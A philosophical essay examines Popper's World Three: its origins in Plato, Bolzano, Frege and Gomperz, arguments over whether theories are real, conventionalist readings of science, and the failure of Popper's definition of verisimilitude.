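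According to Popper, the French physicist Paul Langevin was apparently the first to think that Einstein's formula might explain the Sun's output. By the end of the 1930s physicists had worked out how hydrogen in the Sun could fuse into helium. The process converts about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Fusing a tenth of the Sun's mass would keep it shining for about 10 billion years.

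The new theory implied that the Sun also gives off neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost unhindered. In the late 1960s Raymond Davis began looking for them with a tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine. He found only about a third as many as the theory predicted.

| Step | The Sun's energy |
|---|---|
| P1 | What keeps the Sun shining? |
| TT | Burning coal; contraction; fusion of hydrogen |
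| EE | The first two would not last long enough; fusion predicts too many neutrinos |
| P2 | Where are the missing neutrinos? |

The fault might have been in the theory of the Sun, in Davis's experiment, or in what physicists believed about neutrinos. In 2001 and 2002, physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed that many neutrinos change on their way to the Earth into types that Davis could not detect. Neutrinos can change type only if they have mass, but the standard theory of particles had treated them as massless. Physicists then had to explain where the mass came from.

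Popper thought the best measure of scientific progress was how much deeper and less expected the new problem, P2, is than the original problem, P1. By that standard the theory of fusion did very well, since a question about the Sun led to one about the mass of a particle that nobody had heard of in 1907. If someone had explained sunlight by giving the Sun a "light-giving power", the next question would have been where this power comes from, which is the old problem in different words.

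Popper was uneasy that the schema may suggest problems come before theories, because every problem arises from some earlier theory or expectation. For example, nobody could have wondered about the missing neutrinos without a theory that predicted them. He therefore allowed that the sequence could start at any step.

A problem belongs to World Three once someone has stated it, so a scientist may be mistaken about which problem he has solved. Popper thought Kepler had made this mistake. Historians who say so are proposing a theory of their own about Kepler's problem, and other historians can criticise that theory.

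Popper also applied the schema to the evolution of species. If organisms reproduce successfully, they may begin to suffocate their own offspring, and a way of scattering the offspring would solve this new problem. The comparison is limited because mutations occur whether or not they help with any problem, while physicists who proposed explanations for the missing neutrinos had a particular problem in mind. As Persson notes, the consequences of failure also differ, since an amoeba that makes a fatal mistake dies, but a scientist whose theory fails can suggest another one.

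### Plato, Bolzano, Frege and Gomperz

Plato believed in a timeless realm of Forms, such as justice itself or equality itself. Popper credited him with discovering World Three, but disagreed with him about what it contains. Forms correspond to words like "justice", which are neither true nor false. The objects that mattered most to Popper correspond to statements, which can be true or false, such as the false statement "Planets move in circles". Persson reports that Popper thought the Stoics had improved on Plato by including theorems and problems.

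Bernard Bolzano (1781–1848), a philosopher and mathematician in Prague, came much closer to Popper's view. He distinguished "statements in themselves" from anyone's thinking of them. In a 1918 essay, the German logician Gottlob Frege placed the contents of thoughts in a "third realm", separate from physical things and the ideas in people's minds.

| | Main contents | Do people make them? | Do they change? | Are some of them false? |
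|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | Forms | No | No | No; Forms are neither true nor false |
| Bolzano | Statements in themselves | No | No | Yes |
| Frege | Thoughts, in the sense of contents | No | No | Yes |
| Popper | Problems, theories and arguments | Yes | New ones appear, and people revise them | Yes |

Popper's inclusion of false theories distinguishes him from Plato, but not from Bolzano or Frege. His main disagreement with all three is about whether people create the contents of World Three or only discover them. Frege argued that Pythagoras's theorem was true before anyone thought of it, so nobody could have created it. Popper agreed that truth is timeless but denied that theories must be. Mercury already departed slightly from Newton's law in 1600, so the law was as inaccurate then as it is now, but nobody had yet produced Newton's theory.

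Independent discovery may seem to favour Frege's view that contents are eternal over Popper's view that we make them. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of natural selection, and if each made a theory, there should be two theories. Popper could reply that two engineers working separately may produce the same design. He also thought that eternal contents would be harder to understand than ones we made, because it would be a mystery how they could act on us, especially if we could not act on them.

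Heinrich Gomperz (1873–1942), a professor at the University of Vienna (Austria-Forum, *Gomperz, Heinrich*), distinguished objective from subjective thought in a 1908 book. Popper realised only after publishing *Objective Knowledge* that this was ten years before Frege's essay. He thought that Gomperz had taken the distinction from Edmund Husserl, whom Frege had influenced, but that Gomperz did not know of Frege's part because Husserl had not acknowledged it. Popper also suspected, without direct evidence, that Frege had read Gomperz's book, which was published in Jena, where Frege was working.

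Gomperz gave feelings a large role in knowledge and, in Popper's view, ended up with a psychological theory after all. He had also warned the young Popper that he might become a realist like Plato, who believed that ideas were real. Popper disliked the suggestion. He later came to regard theories as real, but he still kept concepts and their meanings out of World Three.

### From 1934 to 1972

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper reported that he came to put logic before the study of thought processes while writing his doctoral thesis. Much of his later view is already present in his 1934 book. Its opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, says that someone must formulate a statement before anyone can examine it logically. It also says that scientists test a theory by looking for relations such as equivalence, derivability, compatibility and incompatibility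 between its conclusions and other statements. Popper gave the same four examples in 1978, when he explained how the contents of World Three are related. The 1934 book also compares the testing of theories to a struggle for survival.

In 1934 Popper did not claim that these contents make up a world of their own. He recalled that he had long doubted whether they were real and had published nothing about World Three until he decided that they were. He lectured on it to his seminar in London in 1960 and presented it in a 1967 address, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", which he included in *Objective Knowledge* in 1972. He first called it the "third world" and later changed the name.

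Popper later added problems and arguments to the statements he began with, and came to see theories as products that affect the people who make them. He compared theories to honey, which bees produce and must eat to produce more. But the logical distinctions he drew in 1934 do not depend on these additions. Someone who regards World Three as a convenient fiction can still agree that a report of a white raven contradicts the law that all ravens are black.

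## Are the contents of World Three real?

In his 1978 lecture Popper argued that theories exist alongside stones and pains. Someone could reject this claim and still distinguish thinking from what is thought. Popper defended it against materialists, who hold that only physical things exist, and dualists, who hold that only physical things and minds exist. His materialist friends accused him of "hypostatization", which means treating a fiction as if it were a thing.

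Popper used Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to explain the views of materialists and dualists. A materialist says that only the symphony's physical embodiments exist, and that "the symphony" is just a convenient way of talking about them. A dualist adds the experience of listening, which people travel for miles and pay to have. Neither sees a need to suppose that the symphony itself exists as well.

Popper replied that some performances of the Fifth are better than others, and not just because the orchestra plays the right notes. One of the best performances may contain a mistake that a clumsy one avoids. He thought his opponents could only call a performance good because people enjoyed it. He wanted to be able to say that people enjoyed it because it was good, or that it was marvellous even though hardly anyone noticed. He compared listeners to iron filings, which reveal a magnetic field but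 do not create it.

This is an argument that performances have objective merits, not that a symphony exists apart from them. A dualist could say that a performance is a physical event with real merits of balance and timing, just as a bridge may be well built without there being a second, abstract bridge.

### Theories as causes

Popper's main argument starts from what materialists count as real. He supposed that babies first learn to regard things as real by handling them, dropping them and putting them in their mouths. Physicists extend the idea to things too large or too small to handle, and to magnetic fields and X-rays, because these act on ordinary objects, as when X-rays darken a photographic plate. Popper concluded that anything is real if it can act, directly or indirectly, on physical things. He argued that theories are therefore real too, because people have changed the physical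 world far more with theories than with screwdrivers.

Popper's example was the part relativity played in the making of the atom bomb. At Christmas 1938 the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch were trying to explain why uranium seemed to split when neutrons hit it. Meitner worked out that the two fragments would together be lighter than the original nucleus by about a fifth of the mass of a proton. By Einstein's formula, E = mc², that difference is equivalent to about 200 million electronvolts. They had already estimated that the electrical repulsion between the fragments would drive them apart with about the same energy.

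Popper's example is weaker than he thought, because the estimate from electrical repulsion does not use relativity. Robert Serber, who lectured new arrivals at Los Alamos on how the bomb would work, later insisted that the theory of fission did not need relativity. But the estimate does use another theory, so Popper could easily have changed his example.

Dualists object that Meitner's thinking was the cause, not the theory. Materialists describe a chain of physical causes starting in 1909, when Meitner heard Einstein explain the formula at a meeting in Salzburg. Sound waves reached her ears and changed her brain, and 29 years later she made some marks on paper.

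In his autobiography Popper accepted both objections, but said that the theory itself still plays a part. The paper and ink of a physics book have an effect only because they carry a message. He also agreed that a theory can affect the physical world only through a mind that has grasped it. He thought this was true even when computers work out a theory's consequences, because people have to program them and they cannot replace human understanding.

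Popper was right that content helps to explain what people do. Suppose one physicist learns the formula from a German paper and another from an English textbook. The ink, the words and the changes in their brains differ, yet both arrive at 200 million electronvolts. The obvious explanation is that they learned the same formula. But a materialist can accept this and treat the content as something the paper and the textbook have in common, like the pattern of two identical keys. The pattern explains why both keys open the lock, but it is not an additional cause alongside the keys.

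Many philosophers who believe in abstract objects would agree with the materialist here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* describes such objects as non-physical, non-mental and non-causal. Popper wanted theories to be abstract and yet to act on minds, so he needed to explain how. He described grasping a theory as an active process, rather like making it again, but this describes what the thinker does without explaining how the theory acts on the thinker. A magnetic field, by contrast, has a strength at each point, from which physicists can calculate the force on a piece of iron.

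Popper also accepted that, if he was right, the physical world is open to influences from outside it. He argued that human brains have probably changed little in a hundred years while our surroundings have changed beyond recognition, so the change must have started in our theories. But only the general anatomy of the brain has stayed the same. Learning alters the connections between nerve cells, so Meitner's brain differed physically from that of a chemist in 1838, and a materialist would cite those differences to explain the change.

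### Consequences nobody has thought of

Popper replied to the dualists that a theory implies more than anyone has thought of, so it cannot be only an aspect of people's thoughts.

In 1851, for example, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a chess position in which they believed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops. Players accepted this for more than a century. In 1983 Ken Thompson used a computer to work backwards from every possible win, and found that the bishops nearly always win, although it may take them 66 moves. The rules of chess had implied this all along. Anyone who identifies the game with what players think about it will find it hard to say that the players were wrong.

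The usual objection is that this requires only logical relations, not another world. Saying that the rules favour the bishops means that the player with the bishops can legally win whatever the player with the knight does. That sounds like a claim about possible games, not about an object that exists apart from boards and players. Popper described a theory as the content of "some possible as well as some actual thought processes", but a critic can reply that merely possible thoughts are not things.

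Popper distrusted objections of this kind. Quine had asked why anyone should believe in mental states when bodily states, which exist anyway, could serve the same purpose. In a 1966 lecture Popper answered that people could have dismissed chemistry in the same way, by declaring that every chemical state is some physical state or other. They would then have had no reason to find out which. When physicists do explain the findings of chemistry in detail, we learn a great deal about both subjects. By this standard, critics of World Three should show how to describe logical relations without mentioning contents, not just assert that it can be done.

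It is hard to explain what follows from a theory without referring to abstract objects. In the standard definition, a statement follows from a theory if it is true in every model in which the theory is true, but models are usually sets, which are abstract. Another approach is to talk only about sentences and the rules for deriving one from another. But most of a theory's consequences are sentences that nobody has ever written or spoken, so they aren't physical objects either.

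The argument therefore gives some support to the claim that abstract contents exist, but not to the claim that they act on anything. A consequence that nobody ever thinks of will never affect a physical thing. Popper could reply that he counted as real whatever *may* have such an effect, and that someone may yet think of it. But this makes the causal test much less demanding, because the unthought consequence would count as real for what it might do if circumstances were different, whereas a magnetic field counts as real for what it does.

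### Cohen's objection

In 1980 the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a problem for the view that World Three contains everything its theories imply. An inconsistent theory implies every statement, so a single one would put every statement into World Three. Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, whose first volume appeared in 1893, was such a theory. Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege in 1902 that its axioms led to a contradiction. World Three would therefore have contained every statement since 1893, including the theory of relativity and its denial. It could not have grown after that, but Popper said that World Three grows.

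The philosopher J. L. Mackie apparently made a similar objection, based on pairs of theories that contradict each other. McEvoy (2011), in *Mackie on Popper and Popper in reply*, remembers putting it to Popper at his home in about 1988. Popper picked up a coffee cup to represent World Three and said that we could put in a piece of paper with a statement on it, and then another with its denial. The cup would then contain a contradiction, but it would not itself be a contradiction, and it would not fill up with other pieces of paper.

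A recollection more than twenty years later is poor evidence of Popper's exact words, but the reply works against Mackie's version. Newton's and Einstein's theories contradict each other, so together they imply every statement. But we don't have to treat them as a single theory just because both belong to World Three.

The reply does not work against Cohen's version, because Frege's contradiction is on one piece of paper. A contradiction implies every statement, so if the content of a theory is the set of its consequences, as Popper suggested, the content of Frege's system includes every statement. All inconsistent theories would then have the same content, and Frege's system would have no more content than "It is raining and it is not raining". This can't be right, since later logicians were able to save much of Frege's work by dropping the axiom that caused the contradiction.

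Popper could avoid the problem by counting as members of World Three only the theories, problems and arguments that people have stated. On this view, Frege added a theory in 1893, and Russell added an argument against it in 1902. Unstated consequences would be facts about the theories rather than further members, just as a stone's chemical composition is a fact about the stone whether or not anyone has analysed it. Popper would have to give up saying that World Three produces new objects without our help, but he could still say that theories have consequences that the people who made them did not expect.

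### Made, yet timeless

The natural numbers were Popper's clearest example of something in World Three that has no physical embodiment. People invented a way of counting in which they can always add one more, so the sequence never ends, and no book or brain could contain all of it. They then discovered properties they had not intended, such as that some numbers, like 13, are prime, which means that no smaller number except 1 divides them exactly.

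Euclid proved that there is no largest prime. Multiplying the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) and adding 1 gives 30,031. Dividing this by any of the six leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors, 59 and 509, must be new ones. The same method produces at least one new prime from any finite list of primes. Popper emphasised that we cannot change this result, even though we invented the numbers.

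Many philosophers of mathematics draw a different conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) explains, platonists hold that numbers exist independently of us and our language, thought and practices. On their view, mathematicians discover truths about numbers and do not invent them. Popper wanted to keep both invention and discovery, which leads to a puzzle:

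1. People created the number 13 when they invented counting.
2. Thirteen has always been prime.
3. Nothing has any properties before it exists.

These statements cannot all be true. Platonists reject the first. The second is hard to give up, because even long before there were people, 13 pebbles could not have formed two or more equal rows with more than one pebble in each.

Popper answered that platonists confuse the status of logical relations, which are timeless, with that of the things those relations connect. A triangle that someone draws on flat paper this afternoon is new, for example, but the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180° holds for every flat triangle, whenever anyone draws it.

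This solves the puzzle if we read "Thirteen has always been prime" as a general claim about anything people could count, including the pebbles. The claim does not imply that an object called 13 existed before people did. But if the general claim is enough, it is unclear what the object adds. The facts about primes then follow from the rules of counting, just as the facts about bishops and knights follow from the rules of chess, and the argument from numbers faces the same objections as the argument from unthought consequences.

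Popper believed that mathematicians and numbers interact causally. He compared a number to someone sitting for a portrait, who is passive but still influences the painter. The comparison is poor because light travels from the sitter to the painter, who can see the change if the sitter smiles. Nothing travels from the number 13 to a mathematician, and the number never changes. The influences we can trace come from teachers, books and the mathematician's own calculations.

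Being made by people does not in itself make something unreal. Chakrabarty (2014), in *A Philosophical Inquiry into the Character of Material Artifacts*, discusses metaphysicians who have doubts about tools and machines because these depend on human intentions. She thinks Popper's test avoids this prejudice because it depends on what a thing can do, not where it came from. A clock exists only because someone intended to make one, yet its maker may be wrong about how well it will keep time in hot weather. She is right about clocks, but a clock can surprise its maker in this way because its metal parts expand in the heat. A number has no such parts, so the comparison does not explain how something that is not physical can surprise the people who made it.

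### The destroyed libraries

In "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", Popper asked readers to imagine two disasters. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools and everything they have learned about using them, but keep their libraries and their ability to learn from books. Popper thought civilisation could recover after much suffering. In the second, they lose the libraries as well, and he thought recovery would take many thousands of years. He offered the difference as evidence that World Three is real and partly independent of anyone's mind.

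The first kind of recovery has happened on a small scale. In about 1295 the Byzantine monk Maximus Planudes found a copy of Ptolemy's *Geography*, more than a thousand years after Ptolemy wrote it. The copy apparently had no maps, but it listed coordinates for some 8,000 places and explained how to draw a map from them. Scholars used it to produce Ptolemy's maps again.

Books are not always enough, however. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s and found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone. Everyone who built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one. If all practical skill disappeared, survivors with complete libraries might take much longer to recover than Popper imagined.

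The main objection is that books are physical things and are useless without readers. Popper allowed for readers by assuming that people could still learn. The physical nature of books is a more serious problem, because the survivors of the first disaster have a great deal of printed paper that the survivors of the second lack. A materialist can therefore explain the different outcomes without mentioning World Three.

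A better experiment would keep the paper and change only the content. Suppose that every book in the libraries has the same ink and paper, but the letters are in random order. The survivors would be no better off than if the libraries had burned down. If they had the original texts on microfilm instead, they could recover even without any printed pages. So the content matters more than the paper. But a materialist can answer, as in the case of the two keys, that the survivors need the right physical pattern and the ability to respond to it.

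Popper's view that lost books still belong to World Three creates a further difficulty. Aristotle, for instance, seems to have written a book about comedy that has not survived. If such books still exist in World Three, then so do all the theories in the burned libraries. World Three would be the same after both disasters. Only the physical copies would differ, so the difference in outcomes would be evidence for their importance. To use the experiment as he wanted, Popper would have to say that theories disappear when nobody remembers them and no record is left.

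### Niiniluoto's defence

The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, in *Realism, Relativism, and Constructivism* (1991), accepts a World Three that depends on Worlds One and Two. It includes material artefacts, social institutions and abstract cultural entities. He holds that the physical world came first and is more fundamental, and that consciousness and culture are products of its history. In a later essay, "World 3: A Critical Defence" (2006), quoted in Wikipedia's *Popper's three worlds*, he says the most important difference between Popper and platonism is that Popper's World Three is created by human beings.

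Niiniluoto points out that some properties of physical objects depend on social consensus. A banknote weighs about a gram whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is worth £10 only because people accept it as money. He adds that truths about such things need not depend on anyone's interests. English speakers created the English language, but a linguist can still describe its grammar incorrectly, and wanting people to speak differently does not make the description correct.

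A theory could exist in much the same way. It begins when someone states it, and lasts as long as people remember it or have records they can read. It may have unwelcome consequences that its author did not foresee, as a badly drafted law may. Numbers fit this account less well, because infinitely many of them have never been written down, and no law or currency includes infinitely many unwritten items. A defender of a human-made World Three could say that people made only the rules for counting, and that the rest follows from them.

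Popper himself sometimes made equally modest comparisons. He wrote in his autobiography that World Three is as real as a language, or as a social institution such as a university or a police force. This is more plausible than his remark in the same chapter that theories are more or less as real as tables and chairs. A university can replace its buildings and its staff, so it is not identical with either, yet few people would call it a fiction. It can also dismiss a professor, but only because people meet, vote and send a letter. A materialist can accept all of this without supposing that anything outside the physical world caused those actions.

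## Is scientific knowledge true by agreement?

Popper rejected the view that theories are true because scientists have agreed to accept them, but a critic can find a good deal of support for it in his own work. Someone might conclude this if theories exist in much the same way as universities, because agreement makes some facts about universities true. A person is a professor, for example, because a university has agreed to appoint her.

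### The conventionalist reading

On this reading, scientific knowledge consists of conjectures that scientists have agreed to use and have not yet agreed to reject. These agreements belong to World Three, so a theory in a library stays the same whatever any one reader thinks of it.

Popper called the rules of method conventions. He held that scientists accept observation reports by decision, and that they may keep a law until an accepted report contradicts it. They don't have to establish that any statement is true. In his 1934 book, Popper explained how to describe science without the words "true" and "false". Instead of calling a theory false, we can say that it contradicts certain accepted basic statements, and we can treat their acceptance as "the result of a conventional decision". He ended the book by saying that science "can never claim to have attained truth, or even a substitute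 for it".

Thornton calls Popper's account of basic statements implicitly conventionalist, and finds it very hard to reconcile with Popper's view that science moves closer to the truth. If every refutation depends on a free decision, the history of refuted theories looks like a record of scientists' decisions, and it is unclear why those decisions should lead towards the truth.

Some changes in scientific knowledge come about by agreement. In August 2006, astronomers meeting in Prague voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, which reduced the number of planets in the solar system from nine to eight even though Pluto itself had not changed.

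### Making, accepting and being right

The astronomers in Prague voted on the meaning of the word "planet". By their definition, a planet has to orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. They could not decide by vote whether Pluto had cleared its neighbourhood, because that depends on the other icy bodies near its orbit. Pluto would still share its neighbourhood with them even if everyone had agreed that it did not.

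The conventionalist reading fails to distinguish between making a statement, accepting it, and its being true. Popper's comparison with a jury helps to separate them. In 1896 a London jury convicted Adolf Beck of swindling several women, who had identified him. In 1904 a second jury convicted him of similar frauds, but soon afterwards the police arrested the real swindler, and Beck received a pardon.

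In 1896 a jury convicted Adolf Beck of cheating several women. The verdict made him a convict, since a convict is someone a court has found guilty, but the jurors were wrong about what he had done, even though no one could prove it until 1904. Agreement among scientists likewise makes a theory accepted without making it true. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that the continents move and did not accept the idea until the 1960s, although the Atlantic had been widening by a couple of centimetres a year throughout that time.

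A conventionalist can reply that we call the first verdict false only because people later agreed on a different one. The later agreement is how we found out that the first verdict was false. But if truth were simply whatever people currently agree on, Beck would have been a swindler until 1904 and then stopped being one, although the frauds were long past.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested a better version, in which the truth is what investigators would agree on in the end. This allows for mistakes along the way. However, if the real swindler had died unnoticed in 1903, investigators might have agreed forever that Beck was guilty. Peirce could reply that enough evidence would have led them to the right answer, but "enough" would then have to mean enough to show what actually happened.

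### Bloor's social World Three

David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, proposed in 1974 that Popper's World Three was really the social world. He restated the idea in a lecture, published as Bloor (1984), *A Sociological Theory of Objectivity*. Some beliefs seem impersonal, stable and about something real. In Bloor's view, they have these features because they are social institutions.

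Popper wanted to explain how knowledge can belong to no particular person, and Bloor offered an explanation that needs no abstract objects. Bloor argued that physics is what physicists know, but the class of physicists is not itself a physicist, so physics is "knowledge without a knowing subject", as Popper required. The political scientist J. W. Grove, who had attended Popper's first London lectures, sets out this argument to attack it in *Popper “demistificiran”*. He replies that knowledge is objective because later people can examine and criticise it, whether or not they belong to the group, and not because the group agrees on it.

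Grove admits that some of Popper's examples fit Bloor's interpretation. In one, someone remarks that, given the present state of knowledge about mathematical proof, Fermat's last theorem may be undecidable, meaning that nobody can prove or refute it from the usual axioms. "The present state of knowledge" does sound like the condition of a discipline. But when Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, he changed what mathematicians knew without changing what followed from their axioms.

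Unnoticed contradictions illustrate the same point more sharply. Frege's system let any condition define a class, so it allowed a class of all classes that are not members of themselves. That class is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Until Russell found this contradiction in 1902, Frege and his few readers had taken the system to be consistent. Its axioms led to a contradiction even though no group had agreed that they did.

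Bloor could answer that Frege's own practice already committed him to the contradiction, which is more subtle than saying that logicians created it by accepting Russell's argument. By a "convention" Bloor means a pattern of behaviour and judgment that comes before any stated rule. On this view, axioms do not determine by themselves what follows from them. People with the same training draw the same conclusions, and their shared practice determines where disputes end.

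If the group's practice had already settled before 1902 that Frege's axioms were inconsistent, then it committed the group to something every member would have denied. What follows from a theory would then not depend on what the group agrees about it. If the practice had not settled the matter, Frege could have rejected Russell's conclusion without making a mistake. He did not think he could, and replied within a week that the discovery had shaken the basis on which he had hoped to build arithmetic.

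Bloor conceded that his interpretation went against Popper's intentions, and was amused that defenders of objective knowledge used those intentions against him. This is a fair debating point, since Popper himself said that authors may misunderstand their own theories. But whatever Popper intended, his theory conflicts with Bloor's view. Bloor had written in 1974, according to Grove, that the authority of truth is the authority of society, whereas in Popper's theory a statement can be false even if everyone accepts it.

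Bloor's proposal works better as an account of how scientists accept theories and keep them in use. Jeremy Shearmur, another of Popper's former assistants, opposes a social interpretation of World Three but allows a partly social interpretation of the rules of method. He adds that institutions may act as such rules, so that the content of our ideas is not always what we take it to be. For instance, if medical journals print only successful trials, doctors may think that a drug has passed every test when they know only that it passed the published ones.

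### Truth and instruments

In 1934 Popper was cautious about the word "true" because it was hard to explain what it means for a statement to correspond to the facts. A sentence about ravens, for example, does not resemble ravens. He did not doubt that there is a truth to find. In the same passage he allowed the word, and said that a statement we now call false was false yesterday too, even if we took it for true.

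Soon afterwards he met the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had found a way round this. Tarski's method uses a second language, a "metalanguage", in which we can both name the sentences of the first and describe the things they are about. Using English to talk about German, for example, we can say:

"Alle Raben sind schwarz" is true if and only if all ravens are black.

The left side names a sentence and the right side describes some birds. For formalised languages, Tarski showed how to define "true" so that every equivalence of this kind follows from the definition. He started from conditions that objects may satisfy, such as being black if they are ravens, and counted a universal law as true if every object satisfies its condition. Popper wrote that after learning this he no longer hesitated to speak of truth, although his views on science stayed fundamentally the same.

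Tarski's definition does not prove realism, and Tarski did not claim that it did. Someone who believes that agreement makes ravens black can accept that "Alle Raben sind schwarz" is true if and only if all ravens are black. But that condition concerns only ravens, not what anybody thinks of them. To turn truth into agreement, a conventionalist has to add that all ravens are black whenever everyone agrees that they are. A single white raven that nobody has seen would make this added claim false.

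Popper also opposed the pragmatists who defined truth as usefulness or success. He argued that we would then need a new, timeless concept for what "true" means now. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, was useful for predicting eclipses in 1300, but we still need a way to say that the Sun was not going round the Earth at the time.

Instrumentalists avoid the question by treating theories as tools for prediction that are neither true nor false. Popper agreed that people use theories as instruments, but denied that theories are "nothing but instruments". In *Conjectures and Refutations* he argued that instrumentalists cannot make sense of refutation. We can keep an instrument for other jobs if it fails at one, but a theory that makes one false prediction is false. Navigators still work out a ship's position by treating the stars as if they were fixed to a sphere that turns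 round the Earth, and nobody thinks that modern astronomy has refuted this method. Physicists, however, cared that Mercury's orbit shifted by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, even though the discrepancy made no difference to navigators.

An instrumentalist can reply that physicists want a single instrument that works everywhere, and look for failures to build a better one. This explains their interest in Mercury just as well, so Popper's argument is not decisive. But an instrumentalist who gives this reply must accept that physicists want correct predictions even where they have no practical use. That aim differs from Popper's only in leaving out a theory's claims about things nobody can observe.

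### Closer to the truth

Popper wanted to say that a false theory can still be a good approximation to the truth. Instrumentalism is most tempting when scientists knowingly use such a theory, as engineers do with Newton's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains why Popper needed the idea of approximation to the truth. He believed that science aims at truth, that it makes progress, and that its theories are probably all false. These beliefs fit together only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. For example, there are eight planets, so "There are nine planets" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "There are nine billion planets".

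Popper called closeness to the truth "verisimilitude", and proposed a definition of it in about 1960. He divided the consequences of a theory into the true ones, its truth content, and the false ones, its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if:

1. Every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A.
2. Every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B.
3. A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

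The definition measures closeness to the *whole* truth, so it can also rank true statements. "There are between seven and nine planets" is closer than "There is at least one planet" because it gives more information. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* points out that the definition also gave Popper's method a purpose. If every experiment that refutes theory A also refutes theory B, but A makes some successful predictions that B does not, scientists can treat the results as corroborating the conjecture that A is closer to the truth, even though both theories are false.

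In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that the definition never ranks one false theory above another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the short proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Suppose A is false, so it has at least one false consequence, f. By the third condition, A can be better than B in only two ways.

- **A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks.** The statement "a and f" follows from A, and it is false because f is false. It does not follow from B, since B would then imply a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which breaks the second condition.
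- **B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks.** In logic, "If f, then g" is false only when f is true and g is false. Since f is false, the statement is true. It follows from B, because g does. It does not follow from A, since A implies f and would then imply g as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which breaks the first condition.

For example, let A be "There are nine planets" and B "There are nine billion planets". A has the true consequence that there are fewer than a million planets, and the false consequence that there are more than eight. Together these give "There are more than eight planets but fewer than a million", which is false and follows from A but not from B. B implies "If there are exactly nine planets, there are more than a million", which is true because there are not exactly nine planets but does not follow from A. So by Popper's definition neither theory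 is closer to the truth.

The proof assumes only that A is false, so the definition can still rank a true theory above a false one. But Popper mainly needed it to compare two false theories, such as Kepler's and Newton's.

Popper accepted the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his admission that he should have seen the problem, and his suggestion that verisimilitude may make sense only relative to particular problems. He also said that a precise definition was unnecessary, a reaction that Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls disappointing.

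Popper was tempted to solve this problem by comparing truth contents and ignoring falsity contents, but this makes it too easy to improve a false theory. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" implies everything that "There are nine planets" does. It also implies something true that the shorter theory doesn't: "Either there are eight planets or all planets are made of green cheese", which is true because there are eight. By this standard, adding the false claim about cheese brings the theory closer to the truth.

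### What later definitions achieve

The proof relies on artificial compounds such as "a and f". Some later philosophers, including Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, therefore count only the consequences they consider relevant. Others, beginning with Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, ask how closely the situations a theory allows resemble the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this approach with the weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy, and only these features matter. A claim that settles all three may be wrong about none, one, two or three of them. If a claim leaves something open, one simple method is to average the number of mistakes over all the cases it allows.

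| Claim | Mistakes in each case it allows | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 1 |
| Hot or cold | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 |

This puts the three false claims in a sensible order, which Popper's definition could not do. It also ranks "Cold, rainy and windy" above the tautology "Hot or cold", which is true but useless.

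Averaging has some odd results, however. "It is hot or dry" scores 1.5, while the weaker claim "It is hot, dry or windy" scores about 1.43, so a true claim can be further from the truth than a weaker one. Other ways of combining the numbers avoid this but have odd results of their own, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

Miller raised a more serious objection. We can call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. We can then describe any weather in the example by saying whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The actual weather is all three. "Cold, rainy and windy" becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", which has three mistakes. "Cold, dry and still" becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan", which has only one. Counting mistakes now ranks the two claims in the opposite order, although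 they are about the same weather.

People choose their vocabulary, so if closeness to the truth depends on which words we treat as basic, it seems to be partly a convention, as a conventionalist would say. A realist can answer that some words mark real divisions in nature and others do not. Rain is a physical process, while "Minnesotan" weather groups together two kinds of weather that have nothing in common. This answer is plausible for rain but harder to apply to the basic concepts of physics. It is also awkward for Popper, who thought that disputes about words and concepts were seldom worth having.

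The failure of Popper's definition does not affect the idea of truth. "There are nine planets" is false whatever vocabulary we use to measure how false it is. We can also still compare theories on a particular question. Newton's theory gives too small an advance for Mercury's perihelion, while Einstein's figure is within the uncertainty of the measurements. Popper's suggestion about particular problems works well here. Physicists choose which quantity to compare, but their choice does not determine which theory gives the more accurate figure.

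Popper was left without a clear meaning for the general claim that science gets closer to the truth. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) argues that the informal idea is good enough, and that if later theories are more truthlike, it hardly matters that all of them may turn out false. Johansson is right that people can use a concept without a formal definition. But Miller's example suggests that our informal judgments may conflict when we describe the same theories in different terms, and an informal notion gives us no way to settle the conflict.

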